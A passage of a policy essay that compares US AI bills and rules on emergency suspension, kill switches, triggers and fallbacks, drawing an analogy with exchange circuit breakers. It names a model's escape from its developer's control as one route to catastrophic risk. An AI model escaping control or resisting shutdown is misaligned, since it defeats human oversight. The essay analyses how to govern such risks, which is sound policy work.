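Of the bills in Congress, the FRONTIER Act has the most fully specified emergency procedure. Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the July version, which she has since revised. That version would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The term roughly means a present or impending risk that the model contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in one of several ways, such as a cyberattack or escape from its developer's control.

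A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, with renewal only on a fresh finding. Every order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, whereas CME never published conditions for switching back from the Bachelier model. The Secretary would have to lift an order once the developer met its conditions or the risk passed.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals. The MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and set binding safety standards. The government could also require a developer to specify and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow. Such a limit resembles a threshold fixed in advance, though it applies to development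 and not to a model that has stopped working while a customer is using it.

In Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), one of the draft's sponsors describes its emergency power as reserved for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Hashim and colleagues expect that power to be available almost immediately, while most of the other measures would take 18 months to start.

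| Rule or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Does it demand a trigger? | Does it demand a fallback? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, oversight and robustness | Law, not yet in application for high-risk uses | No | A safe stop, with a backup optional |
| AI Act, monitoring and incidents | Law, of little effect until the high-risk rules apply | Yes, without a number | No |
| NIST framework | Voluntary | In general terms | In general terms |
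| Developers' safety frameworks | Company policy | Yes, for dangerous capabilities | A pause or more safeguards |
| White House commitments | Voluntary | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Yes, imminent catastrophic risk | No |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | No, but release needs approval | No |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Yes, serious and immediate danger | No |

The bills target the largest models and the worst outcomes. The July version of FRONTIER covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, far more than a hospital's triage model would use. Most narrow systems in the US would stay under the rules of their own sector, such as the bank guidance on models.

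### Emergency stops and their critics

The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced in July 2026, is the proposal most like an exchange's circuit breaker. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to use it, in consultation with the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).

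It is unclear whether the department could act before a model causes catastrophic harm. The account on Lieu's website refers to systems that could cause such harm, but Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* describes orders issued after a deployed model has caused it. A company that defied an order could face fines of up to $20 million a day.

CME's circuit breaker paused trading automatically after a price move of a size traders knew beforehand. The bill instead relies on an official to recognise a catastrophe and decide how to respond. This suits rare events that nobody can define with a number, but it is bound to be slower than an automatic trigger. Slowing a model down is a useful middle course, because customers keep some service while the authorities find out what is wrong.

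California may go further. On 7 December, state senators introduced bills that would ensure there are emergency shutdown plans for unsafe AI and impose a moratorium on self-improving systems, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). Writing a plan beforehand is closer to CME's approach than merely having the power to give orders.

The closest match to the argument for a published procedure is *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, published in November 2026 by Bureau of AI, a website for risk managers. It points out that a law can authorise a shutdown in one sentence, but that it is harder to establish what evidence triggers the shutdown, who may order it and whether anyone has tested it. These are the second, third and fourth premises above, applied to shutting a system down instead of replacing it.

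Others doubt that such terms can be defined precisely. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a proposed federal framework, discusses the phrase "critical safety incident" and notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, there was still no settled definition of an incident that companies must report. The framework also let developers release a model if the government evaluator did not finish in time. That deadline makes release the default, whereas a switching procedure should default to the safer course when nobody reaches a decision.

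Campaigners' more basic complaint is that companies shouldn't set their own thresholds at all. Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), and other groups wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September that voluntary transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards. CME's failure to explain its thresholds gives them some support. But a regulator that sets one threshold for every hospital would know less than each hospital does about its patients and staff. A workable rule would let the operator set the threshold but require it to publish the threshold, the reasoning and the results.

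An order to stop a widely used general-purpose model would also leave every customer needing its fallback at once, and many would turn to the same few competing models. None of the three bills in Congress appears to address this problem.
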